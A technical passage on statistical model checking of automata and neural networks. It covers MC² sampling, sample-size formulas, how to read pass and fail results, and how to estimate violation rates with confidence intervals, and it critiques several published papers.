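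Automata for text easily break this condition. For example, suppose an automaton records only whether the last letter was a or b. It can move from the start to either letter's state and then alternate between the two. Because it can enter this loop at either state, the graph is not reducible. A finite abstraction of a character predictor would probably have many such loops.

The preparatory search also has to visit every state, so the method could work only on a finite abstraction, not on the network itself. Even then, according to Oudinet and colleagues, it needs about as much memory as a standard exhaustive search, which removes much of the usual reason for sampling.

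### Violations that the sampler can never draw

A sampler can also give q = 0 for a system that has violations. *Proving Non-Inclusion of Büchi Automata based on Monte Carlo Sampling* (Li, Turrini and colleagues, 2020) shows how this happens when every run stops at its first repeated state. In its example, the automaton can read a and stay in state s₁, or read b and move to s₂, where it reads b forever. Stopping at the first repeat produces only the lassos for "aaa…" and "bbb…". Both texts satisfy the property "a text that begins with a never contains b", but the automaton can also produce "abbb…", which violates it. To produce "abbb…", the automaton must visit s₁ twice before moving to s₂, and the sampler always stops at the second visit.

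Grosu and Smolka prevent the problem by sampling from the system combined with an automaton for the property. After the first a, the property automaton is in a new state, so the second visit to s₁ doesn't count as a repeat. To avoid building this combination, Oudinet and colleagues draw lassos from the system alone and test them afterwards. The example shows that this can miss every violation, even in a reducible graph.

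Li and colleagues also sample from the system alone, because the combination can be extremely large for some specifications. Their sampler lets a run visit the same state up to K times, and at each repeat before that limit it stops with a given probability. With K = 2 it stops at the first repeat, so q is zero in the example. With K = 3 and a stopping probability of 1/2, the sampler reads a with probability 1/2, continues with probability 1/2 and then reads b with probability 1/2, so q = 1/8.

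### What to report with a violation rate

Another person can reproduce a rate only if they can draw runs from the same distribution, and the name of the method is not enough information to do that.

| How the checker draws runs | What to state alongside the rate |
|---|---|
| Random walk | The states and transitions of the model, whether the walk chooses among transitions or successor states, and when a run ends |
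| Random words | The alphabet, the letter probabilities, and t or the fixed length |
| The network's own output | The version of the network, the temperature, any rule for discarding unlikely symbols, the opening texts, and the maximum length |
| Inputs from real use | Where the log came from, the dates it covers, any filtering or removal of duplicates, and how the program drew from it |
| Uniform lassos | The graph, whether it includes the property automaton, and how often a run may revisit a state |

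In every case, the report should also state the exact property and the rule for handling runs that end undecided. Publishing the random seed lets others replay the runs, but it can't replace a description of the distribution, since a different program may produce different runs from the same seed.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues give the formula for P(w) and the default letter probabilities, but not the value of t in their experiments. On the networks trained to imitate random automata, the counterexamples from plain sampling had an average length of 111. This might suggest a t of around 1%, but the evidence is weak because long words may be more likely to fail. Readers can look for the value in their public code.

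## Sampling until the first counterexample

Once the property and the sampling distribution are fixed, the simplest rule for ending the sampling is to stop at the first violation, or after a set number of runs without one. Grosu and Smolka's algorithm MC², short for "Monte Carlo model checking", uses this rule, as does Khmelnitsky and colleagues' algorithm for recurrent networks.

### How MC² works

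MC² draws random lassos from the product of a finite system and a Büchi automaton that accepts the runs violating a property. Each state of the product pairs a state of the system with a state of the automaton. The property holds if and only if no reachable loop in the product contains an accepting state.

Building the whole product would bring back state explosion, so the program computes only the states it walks through. As Grosu and Smolka describe it, the procedure is:

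1. Pick an initial state of the product at random.
2. Number the current state and store it in a table. If the state is accepting, record its number as f, replacing any earlier value.
3. Pick one of the state's outgoing transitions at random and follow it. If the new state isn't in the table, go back to step 2.
4. If the new state is in the table, the walk has closed a loop. The loop contains an accepting state exactly when the new state's number is at most f.
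5. If the loop is accepting, stop and return "false" with the lasso. Otherwise clear the table and start a new walk. After M walks without an accepting loop, return "true".

To illustrate the test in step 4, suppose state 3 is the only accepting state of the four-state automaton from the previous section. The walk 1, 2, 3, 1 numbers the states in order, so f = 3. It returns to state 1, whose number is less than f, so the loop is accepting. The walk 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 also has f = 3, but it returns to state 4, whose number is greater than f. The accepting state is therefore in the stem, which an infinite run passes through only once, so the lasso is clean.

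### How many clean runs are enough

If each run independently violates the property with probability q, then N runs all satisfy it with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. To find a violation with probability 1 − δ, the program needs (1 − q)ᴺ = δ, which gives N = ln δ / ln(1 − q).

This formula requires q, which nobody knows. Grosu and Smolka replace it with a threshold, the smallest violation rate that the check should reliably detect. They write ε for this threshold, but here it is q₀ (which has nothing to do with the starting state of an automaton). The number of runs is then

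M = ln δ / ln(1 − q₀), rounded up.

If q is at least q₀, the probability that all M runs are clean is at most (1 − q₀)ᴹ, which is at most δ.

For example, if q₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, then ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07, so the program needs 299 runs. With 298, the chance of seeing no violations when the true rate is exactly 1% would be 5.004%, just over the 5% limit.

| Threshold q₀ | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% |
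|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Reducing the risk δ from 5% to 0.1% only slightly more than doubles the number of runs M. But detecting rarer violations requires a smaller threshold q₀, and a threshold ten times smaller needs about ten times as many runs. For δ = 5%, M is roughly 3/q₀.

Grosu and Smolka call M optimal. If q equals q₀, the probability of finding no violation in fewer than M runs is above δ, so any check based on independent runs from the same distribution needs at least M runs to give this guarantee.

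M is also only the maximum number of runs. Without a limit, finding the first violation takes 1/q runs on average, so a network that fails on 20% of runs takes about five. A network with no violations always takes all M.

### Time and memory

The running time of MC² grows in proportion to M × D, where D is the length of the longest path that starts at an initial state and never repeats a state. Its memory use grows in proportion to D alone, because it stores one walk at a time. An exhaustive search may also have to store long lists of unexplored successor states, but MC² picks one successor and discards the rest.

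D can still be very large. Grosu and Smolka's earlier algorithm, from *Quantitative Model Checking*, used the same kind of walk. For twenty dining philosophers under a fair scheme that prevents deadlock, it took 19 hours to complete 1,257 runs, none of which found a counterexample, because the average lasso had about 15,000 steps.

For a recurrent network, stopping each run at a fixed length avoids this problem. With 299 runs of at most 200 characters, the program makes no more than 59,800 updates. If each update multiplies a 128-number hidden state by one weight matrix, the whole check takes just under a billion multiplications, which probably takes a laptop about a second. The program also needs no table of visited states. It stores only the current hidden state, the monitor's state and the text so far, which it returns if the run is a counterexample.

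### What the two answers mean

A "false" result comes with a violating run that anyone can replay, so the system certainly violates the property. If the system is a finite abstraction of a network, the run still has to be replayed on the network itself. However, "false" doesn't mean that q is at least q₀. If q is 0.5%, half the threshold in the example, 299 runs will still include a violation about 78% of the time.

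A "true" result is weaker. It means that if the violation rate q were at least q₀, the check would have found a violation with probability at least 1 − δ. In statistical terms, MC² tests the hypothesis that q ≥ q₀ and rejects it if every run is clean, with a probability of at most δ of rejecting it when it is correct.

A result of "true" with δ = 5% does not mean that the property holds with 95% probability. The following table shows why, using the results of a check with q₀ = 1% and δ = 5%, which allows 299 runs.

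| Actual violation rate q | Does the property hold? | Chance of "true" | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes* | 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | No | 74% | 259 |
| 0.5% | No | 22% | 155 |
| 1% | No | 5% | 95 |
| 5% | No | About 1 in 4.6 million | 20 |

*Unless the only violating runs have probability zero under the sampling distribution.

A network with q = 0.1% violates the property, but it passes the check nearly three times out of four. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only violation rates of 1% or more.

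The probability that a passing network satisfies the property also depends on the prior probability that it does. Suppose a company checks 1,000 networks, of which 200 have no violations and 800 have a violation rate of 0.1%. All 200 sound networks pass, and so do about 593 of the faulty ones. Only about 25% of the networks that pass satisfy the property, even though δ is 5%.

The weaker claim that q is below 1% with probability 95% doesn't follow either. If ten of the 1,000 networks have no violations and the other 990 have a rate of exactly 1%, all ten will pass, but so will about 49 of the others. Only 17% of the networks that pass then have a rate below 1%. A Bayesian analysis can give a probability for q after the check, but only by assuming how likely each value was beforehand.

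Published accounts don't always state this correctly. The pseudocode for MC² returns the correct statement that, if q is at least q₀, the probability of needing more than M runs to find a violation is less than δ. But in the text below it, Grosu and Smolka describe the result as a probability below δ that q exceeds q₀, which reverses the conditional probability. Oudinet and colleagues go further, writing that after a check that finds no violation, "the probability that the formula is true is high".

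Li and colleagues, who adapted MC² to compare two automata, make a different mistake. They write that if q is above the threshold, further sampling after M clean runs would find a counterexample with probability below δ. But clean runs don't affect later ones, so if q is above 1%, another 299 runs have a more than 95% chance of finding a counterexample.

How meaningful the threshold is also depends on the sampling distribution. In Oudinet and colleagues' row of states, a random walk reaches the far end with probability 1/2ᵐ. If the lasso that reaches the far end is the only violation and m = 20, a check with 299 runs returns "true" about 99.97% of the time. Finding the violation with 95% probability would take about 3.1 million runs.

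Instead of "true", the program could more accurately report "No violations in 299 runs. If the violation rate were 1% or more, the probability of seeing at least one would be at least 95%", and then describe how it drew the runs.

### The version for recurrent networks

Algorithm 1 of Khmelnitsky and colleagues applies the same stopping rule to random words. It stops at the first word that the classifier wrongly accepts and returns that word as a counterexample. If it finds no such word within a set number of samples, it returns "Property satisfied". Because the words are finite, it doesn't need to look for lassos or construct a product.

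The algorithm has two parameters: the limit ε on the total probability of wrongly accepted words, which corresponds to q₀, and the risk γ, which corresponds to δ. The 2020 preprint gives the number of words as log(2/ε)/(2γ²), where log is the natural logarithm, but this seems to swap the two parameters. Khmelnitsky and colleagues derive the number from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, and that inequality gives log(2/γ)/(2ε²).

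The later versions support this reading. The algorithm has the corrected formula in both the conference version, *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2021), and the journal version, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022). However, the proof in the journal version still has the old formula.

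The swap makes no difference when ε and γ are equal, as they are in the journal's experiments on random automata (0.0005 for both) and on robustness (0.01 for both). But with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, the preprint's formula gives 1,521 words, and a classifier with a violation rate of exactly 0.1% would pass 22% of the time, rather than the promised 5% at most.

The corrected formula is safe but requires far more words than the algorithm needs. With both parameters at 0.05, it requires 738, while the MC² formula requires 59. Hoeffding's inequality limits errors in both directions for an estimate of q based on any number of violations. But the algorithm stops at the first violation, so it can return "Property satisfied" only if none of the N words is a violation, which has probability exactly (1 − q)ᴺ.

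| ε and γ | Words by the corrected formula | Words by the MC² formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 26,492 | 459 |
| 0.0005 | About 16.6 million | About 15,200 |

The gap widens as ε shrinks because the number of words grows with 1/ε² in one formula and roughly with 1/ε in the other. Checking 738 words without finding a violation rules out violation rates above about 0.41% at the same 5% risk, but 59 words are enough if the goal is only to rule out rates above 5%.

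This difference probably affected the published experiments. In the journal version, Khmelnitsky and colleagues checked 138 specifications with both parameters at 0.0005 and a limit of ten minutes per check. Plain sampling found a wrongly accepted word for 122 of them. On average, a check took 92 seconds and tested about 286,000 words, or about 3,100 words a second. At that speed, testing 16.6 million words would take about an hour and a half, so the 16 checks that found nothing probably ran out of time before returning "Property satisfied". With the MC² formula, each could have finished in about five seconds.

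Khmelnitsky and colleagues used fewer samples for the random checks inside their two methods based on automata learning. Each check used (1/ε) × (log(1/γ) + (n + 1) log 2) words, where n is the number of checks already made. With ε and γ both set to 0.0005, the first check takes about 16,600 words, a thousandth of the number for plain sampling. When a network passes the check, part of the difference in running time between these methods and plain sampling therefore comes from the different formulas for sample size.

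The formula includes a term with n because the methods check one automaton after another, and each check adds to the chance of missing a fault. The allowed risk is γ/2 for the first check, γ/4 for the second, and so on, so the total stays below γ.

### When to stop at the first violation

Stopping at the first violation makes the most sense when a single violation is enough to fail the network, as with a classifier that must never accept a malformed file. If the check finds none, the threshold should reflect how much the classifier will be used. A threshold of 1% would be too high for a classifier that handles a million files a day, because a failure rate just below it would mean almost 10,000 failures daily. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at 5% risk takes about three million clean runs, on inputs drawn from a distribution that resembles the real files.

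Sampling until the first counterexample is also a good way to debug a network. After finding a counterexample, an engineer can change the training data or the network and check again. The old counterexample is worth keeping as a test, but the new check needs fresh runs, since a network can learn to handle one string and still have the underlying fault.

Repeated checks raise the risk of passing a bad network by luck. Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions, each with a violation rate of 1%, and gives each one a fresh check of 299 runs. The chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The halving scheme that Khmelnitsky and colleagues use for their repeated checks solves this with relatively few extra runs. With q₀ = 1% and a total risk of 5%, the first check takes 368 runs and each later check takes about 69 more than the one before, so the tenth takes 988.

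The third use is quick rejection. Li and colleagues suggest running their sampler before the slower methods that can prove that one automaton's language includes another's, because an early counterexample makes the proof attempt unnecessary. The same approach works for choosing among many trained networks when any violation rules a network out, since only the networks that pass need a slower check. If 50 candidates each fail on 20% of runs, sampling rejects all of them after about 250 runs in total.

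## What the first counterexample does not tell

When a check stops at the first violation, the engineer has the violating run and N, the number of runs it took to find it. The run proves that q is above zero, but a single value of N is very weak evidence of how far above, even though a network that fails on its third run looks worse than one that lasts until its fiftieth.

### How long the first violation takes

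For the first violation to come on run n, the first n − 1 runs must all be clean and the next one must violate the property. If the runs are independent, this has probability

P(N = n) = (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ × q.

If each run independently has probability q of producing a counterexample, the number of runs N up to and including the first counterexample follows a geometric distribution. Its mean is 1/q and its standard deviation is √(1 − q)/q, which is nearly as large as the mean when q is small. With q = 10%, a check takes 10 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. One check in ten ends on the first run, and about one in twenty takes more than 28. The most likely value of N is 1 whatever q is, because each extra clean run multiplies the probability by 1 − q.

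Suppose the first violation comes on run 3. A very low q would make a violation this early unlikely, and a very high q would make the two clean runs before it unlikely. A standard 95% confidence interval excludes values of q for which the first violation has less than a 2.5% chance of coming on run 3 or earlier, and values for which it has less than a 2.5% chance of coming on run 3 or later.

- The probability of a violation within three runs is 1 − (1 − q)³. Setting this to 0.025 gives q = 1 − 0.975^(1/3), or about 0.84%.
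- The probability that the first two runs are clean is (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.025 gives q = 1 − √0.025, or about 84%.

So the network might fail once in 120 runs or five times in six. The same calculation works for other values of N.

| Run with the first violation | Lower end for q | Upper end for q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.84% | 84% |
| 7 | 0.36% | 46% |
| 20 | 0.13% | 18% |
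| 100 | 0.025% | 3.7% |

A longer wait for the first counterexample lowers both ends of the interval but doesn't reduce the ratio between them. If the counterexample appears on the third run or later, the upper end is at least 100 times the lower end.

The lower end can still be useful. If q is 1% or less, the probability of a violation in the first five runs is at most 4.9%, so a network that fails this early probably doesn't meet a 1% limit. The upper end is less useful because it stays high unless the first violation comes after many runs.

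### Why 1/N overestimates the rate

The natural estimate of q is 1/N, which is one violation divided by the number of runs. Its average value is

E[1/N] = Σ (1/n) × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ × q = q/(1 − q) × Σ (1 − q)ⁿ/n = −q ln q/(1 − q).

The last step uses the series x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …, which equals −ln(1 − x), with x = 1 − q. The average estimate is 0.256 when q is 0.1, more than two and a half times the true rate. It is 0.047 when q is 0.01 and 0.0069 when q is 0.001, so the relative error grows as violations become rarer.

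Checks that end on the first run cause much of the overestimate. They happen with probability q and give an estimate of 100%, so they contribute q × 1 = q to the average. This already equals the true rate, so the contributions from checks that end later push the average above it.

Repeating the check doesn't remove this bias. If an engineer runs 100 separate checks on a network with q = 10% and averages the 100 values of 1/N, the average will be close to 26%. Dividing the 100 violations by the total number of runs gives close to 10%, but that amounts to sampling past the first violation.

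Let N be the number of runs up to and including the first counterexample, and q the probability that a run fails. The only unbiased estimate of q based on N alone is useless. An estimate g(N) is unbiased if g(1) + g(2)(1 − q) + g(3)(1 − q)² + … = 1 for every q, which forces g(1) to be 1 and all the other values to be 0. The estimate is then 100% if the first run fails and zero if the first failure comes later, even though a failure has been observed.

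### Comparing two networks by their first failures

Suppose network A has a violation rate of 0.1 and network B has a rate of 0.2. An engineer runs each network once per round until at least one fails. Each round has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome of a round | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only A fails | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Only B fails | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Both fail | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Neither fails | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

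Suppose network A fails on 10% of random inputs and network B on 20%, and each is tested on one independently drawn input per round until at least one fails. In any round, A alone fails with probability 0.08, and at least one network fails with probability 0.28. Rounds in which neither fails only prolong the test, so A, the better network, fails first with probability 0.08/0.28, or about 29%. B fails first about 64% of the time, and the two tie about 7% of the time. Even if A's failure rate were 1% and B's were 10%, A would still fail first about 8% of the time.

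The same problem affects a comparison of one network before and after retraining. Suppose the first violation came on run 50 before retraining and on run 400 afterwards. This looks like an eightfold improvement. But if q hasn't changed, the probability that the second wait is at least k times the first is

Σ q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − q)ᵏⁿ⁻¹ = q(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ⁺¹),

which approaches 1/(k + 1) as q becomes small. An apparent eightfold improvement therefore happens about 11% of the time when retraining has done nothing. To get this probability down to 5%, the second wait would have to be 19 times as long as the first.

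### The dining philosophers in both modes

In decision mode, Grosu and Smolka tried seven sizes of the dining philosophers problem that can deadlock, and got "false" for all of them. The first deadlock came on run 3 with 4 philosophers, run 7 with 8, run 11 with 12, run 18 with 16, run 20 with 20, run 100 with 30 and run 209 with 40.

In estimation mode, Grosu and Smolka used an algorithm that determined its own number of runs and kept sampling after it found deadlocks. They set it to estimate the satisfaction rate to within a relative error of 10%, with a 1% risk of exceeding that margin.

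| Philosophers | Runs | Without deadlock | With deadlock | Reported satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,169 | 3,957 | 2,212 | 0.637 |
| 5 | 5,526 | 3,834 | 1,692 | 0.688 |
| 6 | 4,922 | 3,590 | 1,332 | 0.731 |
| 7 | 3,975 | 3,048 | 927 | 0.759 |
| 8 | 3,593 | 2,911 | 682 | 0.808 |
| 9 | 2,959 | 2,481 | 478 | 0.836 |
| 10 | 2,884 | 2,454 | 430 | 0.855 |

The reported rates differ slightly from those calculated from the counts. With four philosophers, for instance, 3,957 out of 6,169 is 0.641. This is probably because the algorithm takes its final estimate from its last batch of runs, while the counts cover all runs.

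The verdict is the same for every number of philosophers, but the share of runs that deadlock falls from about 36% to about 15% as the number grows. With this many runs, only the change from nine to ten philosophers is small enough to be due to chance.

The violation rate falls by about 14% with each added philosopher, which is a better description than Grosu and Smolka's apparently linear rise in the satisfaction rate. The rise can't stay linear for long, because at its average pace the satisfaction rate would reach 1 with 14 philosophers, and their decision-mode checks found deadlocks with as many as 40. Extending the 14% decline gives average waits of about 9, 16, 29, 125 and 540 runs for 12, 16, 20, 30 and 40 philosophers. The actual waits of 11, 18, 20, 100 and 209 are well within the scatter of a geometric distribution.

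The waits in decision mode therefore reflect the falling rate, but this is visible only across several sizes. Comparing just two sizes is much less reliable. At the measured rates, if someone repeated the checks with four and eight philosophers, the larger group would deadlock on an earlier run about 25% of the time, and the two would tie about 14%.

For a second property, that a particular philosopher always gets to eat again, the waits contain even less information. The first violation came on run 2 with four philosophers and on run 1 at each of the other six sizes. Those six sizes can't be ranked, and each of their results on its own is consistent with any violation rate from 2.5% to 100%.

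### Why the rate matters for trained networks

An engineer can remove the philosophers' deadlock by changing the rules for picking up forks, but training a network rarely reduces its violation rate to zero. Vengertsev and Sherman found that neither of their two next-character networks satisfied its properties often enough to count as safe. When every candidate network fails on some runs, a long enough check will return "false" for all of them, so the verdict can't help anyone choose among them.

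In 2019, Mangal, Nori and Orso argued in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that correctness properties for neural networks should be probabilistic, for two main reasons. First, a network's inputs come from some distribution, so it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it misbehaves only on very unlikely inputs. Second, learning algorithms are random, which makes it highly unlikely that a trained network behaves correctly on every possible input.

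If what matters is how often a network violates a property, verification does not need to prove that the network is correct on all inputs, and testing needs more than one violating input to show that it fails. For example, a network can satisfy the property "at most 1% of generated texts leave a bracket open" and still generate a text with an open bracket. Only an estimate of q, the proportion of such texts, can show whether the network violates the property.

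Mangal and colleagues call their claims informal hypotheses, and the second reason is probably too strong for simple properties. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, discuss ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. One of its standard properties is that "clear of conflict" must never get the highest score when a distant intruder is much slower than the network's own aircraft. The property fails on 34 of the networks and holds for every permitted input on the other 11. The argument about likely inputs is the better of the two because it doesn't depend on how random the training was.

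An exact verifier returns the same verdict for each of the other 34 networks. Marzari and colleagues propose counting the violating inputs instead. They define the violation rate as the number of violating inputs divided by the number of inputs the property covers. They suggest using it to choose the safest of several models, guide training towards fewer violations, and estimate the probability of an error.

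The experiments by Marzari and colleagues include seven randomly generated networks that all violate the same property. The violation rate is between 8.4% and 13.2% for one network and between 91.7% and 96.2% for another. The researchers picked these networks to have different rates, so the spread isn't typical, but it shows that networks labeled "unsafe" can have very different violation rates.

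The results for ACAS Xu are less convincing. Marzari and colleagues report intervals for five of the networks that fail, and all five intervals include the range from 2.35% to 3.43%, so this count can't rank the networks. Plain sampling does better. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), a later paper, reports a violation rate of 0.75% for one of the five, based on a million random inputs. That estimate has a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points at 99% confidence. The sampling took 0.6 seconds, while the count took 246 minutes for the same network on a different computer and gave an interval from 0.45% to 5.01%.

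The violation rate in these papers weights every permitted input equally, so it equals the probability of an error in use only if real inputs are also evenly distributed. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the inputs follow a given probability distribution and computes a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe.

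In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) studied feed-forward networks trained to steer simulated agents, and measured the share of inputs that lead to an unsafe action. In a robot navigation task, this share averaged 1.7% for their smallest networks and 4.6% for their largest. Both groups contain violations, so verdicts alone would not have shown the difference.

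They also found that unsafe regions moved during training, even between snapshots only 20 updates apart. In a related test, Corsi and colleagues started robots near one network's violating inputs. Robots controlled by that network collided in about 23% of trials, while robots controlled by four other networks trained in the same way collided in only 1% to 3%. The four networks' collision rates were between 17% and slightly over 20% when the robots started near each network's own violating inputs. A counterexample from one network may therefore be a poor test of another, and perhaps of a retrained version of the same network.

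### One isolated fault or many

Marzari and colleagues point out in their second paper that a network with one small area of violations gets the same "unsafe" verdict as a network with many scattered ones. A violation rate only partly solves this. If 2% of a predictor's texts leave a bracket open, the cause might be a single fault with nested brackets or twenty unrelated faults.

To tell them apart, an engineer needs many counterexamples, which means sampling past the first violation. A 2% failure rate gives about 40 failures in 2,000 texts. If all 40 contain nested brackets, they probably come from a single fault, and adding more nested brackets to the training data is a sensible first repair to try. If they have nothing obvious in common, more training on any one pattern probably won't help much.

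Mayr and colleagues learn an automaton for the wrongly accepted strings. An engineer can inspect it for patterns that a single failing string would not reveal, although it may include strings that the network doesn't accept. The automaton shows which strings fail but not how often they occur, so it complements an estimate of q.

### The case for stopping at one violation

If even one violation is intolerable, q does not affect the verdict. A network that must never accept a forged command fails the requirement whether it accepts one in ten or one in ten million. An attacker who finds a forged command that works can also send it repeatedly, and it will work every time.

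Rates can even be misleading in such cases. Corsi and colleagues tested agents in a simple grid world for about 120,000 actions each and saw no collisions. A formal verifier then found violating inputs for every agent, covering between 0.05% and 0.09% of the inputs it searched. The agents probably rarely reached those inputs in ordinary runs. Corsi and colleagues say the violating inputs are hard to find by random testing because they are concentrated in small regions, but concentration alone can't explain the result, because an even sample of 120,000 inputs from those the verifier searched would have included at least 60 violations on average. When Corsi and colleagues started the agents near the violating inputs, the agents collided in about 1% to 2% of trials. If a single collision could injure someone, the violating inputs matter more than the lack of collisions in the original test.

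A failing run is also more useful than a failure rate for repairing the network, because a developer can replay it and watch the probability of a closing bracket fall. Counterexamples can be short, too. The deadlocks that Grosu and Smolka found in decision mode took 8 to 11 steps for every number of philosophers tested, although some other runs with 40 philosophers lasted thousands of steps.

Stopping early also saves a lot of work. While a developer is still fixing obvious faults, an accurate rate has little value, because the next version of the network will have a different rate.

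The program can save the first counterexample for the developer and continue sampling to estimate q. The only real drawback is the extra computation, which is worthwhile when people intend to use a network despite its occasional failures. Suppose a program checks each generated text for open brackets and, if it finds any, discards the text and generates another. The number of attempts per accepted text then follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1 − q). If q is 5%, the generator produces about 1.05 texts for each one it keeps, but if q is 90%, it produces ten. Decision mode would almost certainly return "false" for both generators within 100 runs.

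## Estimating the violation rate and setting the number of runs

A program that keeps sampling past the first counterexample needs another stopping rule. It can stop after a fixed number of runs, after a fixed number of violations, or when the evidence clearly favours one answer over another. These rules support different conclusions, and choosing the wrong one can multiply the computation required by fifty or more.

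The number of runs depends first on how accurate the estimate q̂ of the violation rate q has to be. An absolute margin ε means that q̂ is within ±ε of q. A relative margin η means that q̂ is between (1 − η)q and (1 + η)q. If a network fails on 20% of runs, an absolute margin of one percentage point is probably more accurate than anyone needs. If it fails on 0.1% of runs, that margin is too wide to distinguish it from a network that never fails or one that fails ten times as often. A relative margin of 10% makes sense for both networks, but it amounts to 2 percentage points for the first and 0.01 percentage points for the second, so the second needs far more runs.

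### A fixed number of runs

The simplest method is to choose the number of runs n in advance and divide the number of violations by n. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large error:

P(|q̂ − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the corrected formula from Khmelnitsky and colleagues' algorithm, n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), rounded up. With δ = 5%, a margin of five percentage points requires 738 runs, as before, and a margin of one percentage point requires 18,445.

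The formula doesn't contain q, so an engineer can calculate how many runs are needed before making any. But it has to cover the worst case, q = 50%, where the results vary most, and even there it gives more runs than necessary. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval instead, which uses exact binomial probabilities. For k violations in n runs, the lower end is the value of q at which k or more violations would have probability δ/2, and the upper end is the value at which k or fewer would. In the worst case, this interval needs 9,701 runs for a margin of one percentage point, a little over half as many as Hoeffding's formula requires.

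The exact interval improves on Hoeffding's much more when violations are rare. Suppose a program finds 37 violations in 738 runs, which is about 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for q of 0.01% to 10.01%, while the exact interval is 3.6% to 6.8%.

Many textbooks teach a third interval, the Wald interval, q̂ ± 1.96√(q̂(1 − q̂)/n), which can fail badly. If q is 0.1%, a batch of 500 runs contains no violation 61% of the time, and the formula then gives an interval from zero to zero. The interval therefore contains q only about 39% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Budde and colleagues measured the same 39% for a closely related interval, in an example where a rare outcome with a high value dominates an average.

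They call a method sound if it reaches its stated confidence for every possible rate. Several popular intervals reach that confidence only on average over all rates. In their survey of tools, five of the eight that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs used a sound method by default, and three of those five used the inefficient Hoeffding formula. Of the ten tools that choose the number of runs to meet a given margin, only two used a sound method. Anyone who takes an interval from a tool should check which formula produced it.

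### Stopping after a set number of violations

To estimate q within a relative margin, it is better to fix the number of violations r and let the number of runs N vary. N is then the sum of r independent geometric waiting times, so it has mean r/q and standard deviation √(r(1 − q))/q. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is √((1 − q)/r), which hardly depends on q when q is small. A hundred violations give a typical relative error of about 10% or a little less, whether they take 500 runs or 10,000.

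The obvious estimate, r/N, is slightly too high on average, by a factor of about 1 + (1 − q)/r. The unbiased estimate is

q̂ = (r − 1)/(N − 1).

The stopping rule forces the last run to be a violation, so this estimate leaves that run out and counts the r − 1 violations in the other N − 1 runs. To see that it is exactly unbiased, start from the probability that the r-th violation comes on run n:

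P(N = n) = C(n − 1, r − 1) × qʳ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʳ,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying by (r − 1)/(n − 1) turns C(n − 1, r − 1) into C(n − 2, r − 2). The result is q times the probability that violation number r − 1 comes on run n − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all n, so the average estimate is q.

With r = 1, the formula gives zero whenever the first run is clean, so the only unbiased estimate available from a check in decision mode is useless. With more violations, the estimate quickly becomes informative. If the twentieth violation comes on run 400, the estimate is 19/399, or 4.8%, with an exact 95% interval of 3.1% to 7.3%. The upper end of this interval is 2.4 times the lower end, whereas after a single violation the ratio is usually 100 or more. After a hundred violations, the ratio is about 1.5.

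For a typical relative error of η (the square root of the average squared relative error), this rule needs roughly 1/(η²q) runs. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) showed that when q and η are both small, no other rule that works for every q can do noticeably better in the worst case.

If q is zero, the r-th violation never occurs, so the program also needs a maximum number of runs, set in advance. If it reaches that maximum before the r-th violation, it can report the exact binomial interval for the violations it has found, and the stated confidence still holds.

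### A guaranteed relative margin

A typical error of 10% still leaves a fair chance of a larger one. The stopping rule of Dagum, Karp and colleagues (1995), in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation*, keeps the relative error within η with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever q is. Its steps are:

1. Compute Υ = 4(e − 2) × ln(2/δ)/η², where e ≈ 2.718.
2. Compute Υ₁ = 1 + (1 + η)Υ.
3. Sample until the number of violations reaches Υ₁.
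4. Divide the number of violations by the number of runs.

For η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Υ is about 1,060 and Υ₁ is about 1,166.8, so the program stops at the 1,167th violation. That takes about 5,800 runs if q is 20% and 117,000 if q is 1%. Matching this accuracy at q = 1% with Hoeffding's formula would require an absolute margin of 0.1 percentage points, which takes 1.84 million runs. The engineer would also need to know in advance that q was about 1% to choose that margin.

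Grosu and Smolka's description of this rule is slightly confusing. They call the margin absolute, although their formula is for a relative one. They also give the expected number of runs as Υ, but Υ is close to the number of violations, and the expected number of runs is about Υ₁/q.

More recent work cuts the number of runs needed to about a third. Huber (2013), in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, points out that the constant 4(e − 2), about 2.87, comes from the method of proof, and that a normal approximation suggests 2. His method also stops at a fixed number of violations, r, but instead of counting runs, it adds a random amount to a total R for each run, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The estimate is (r − 1)/R.

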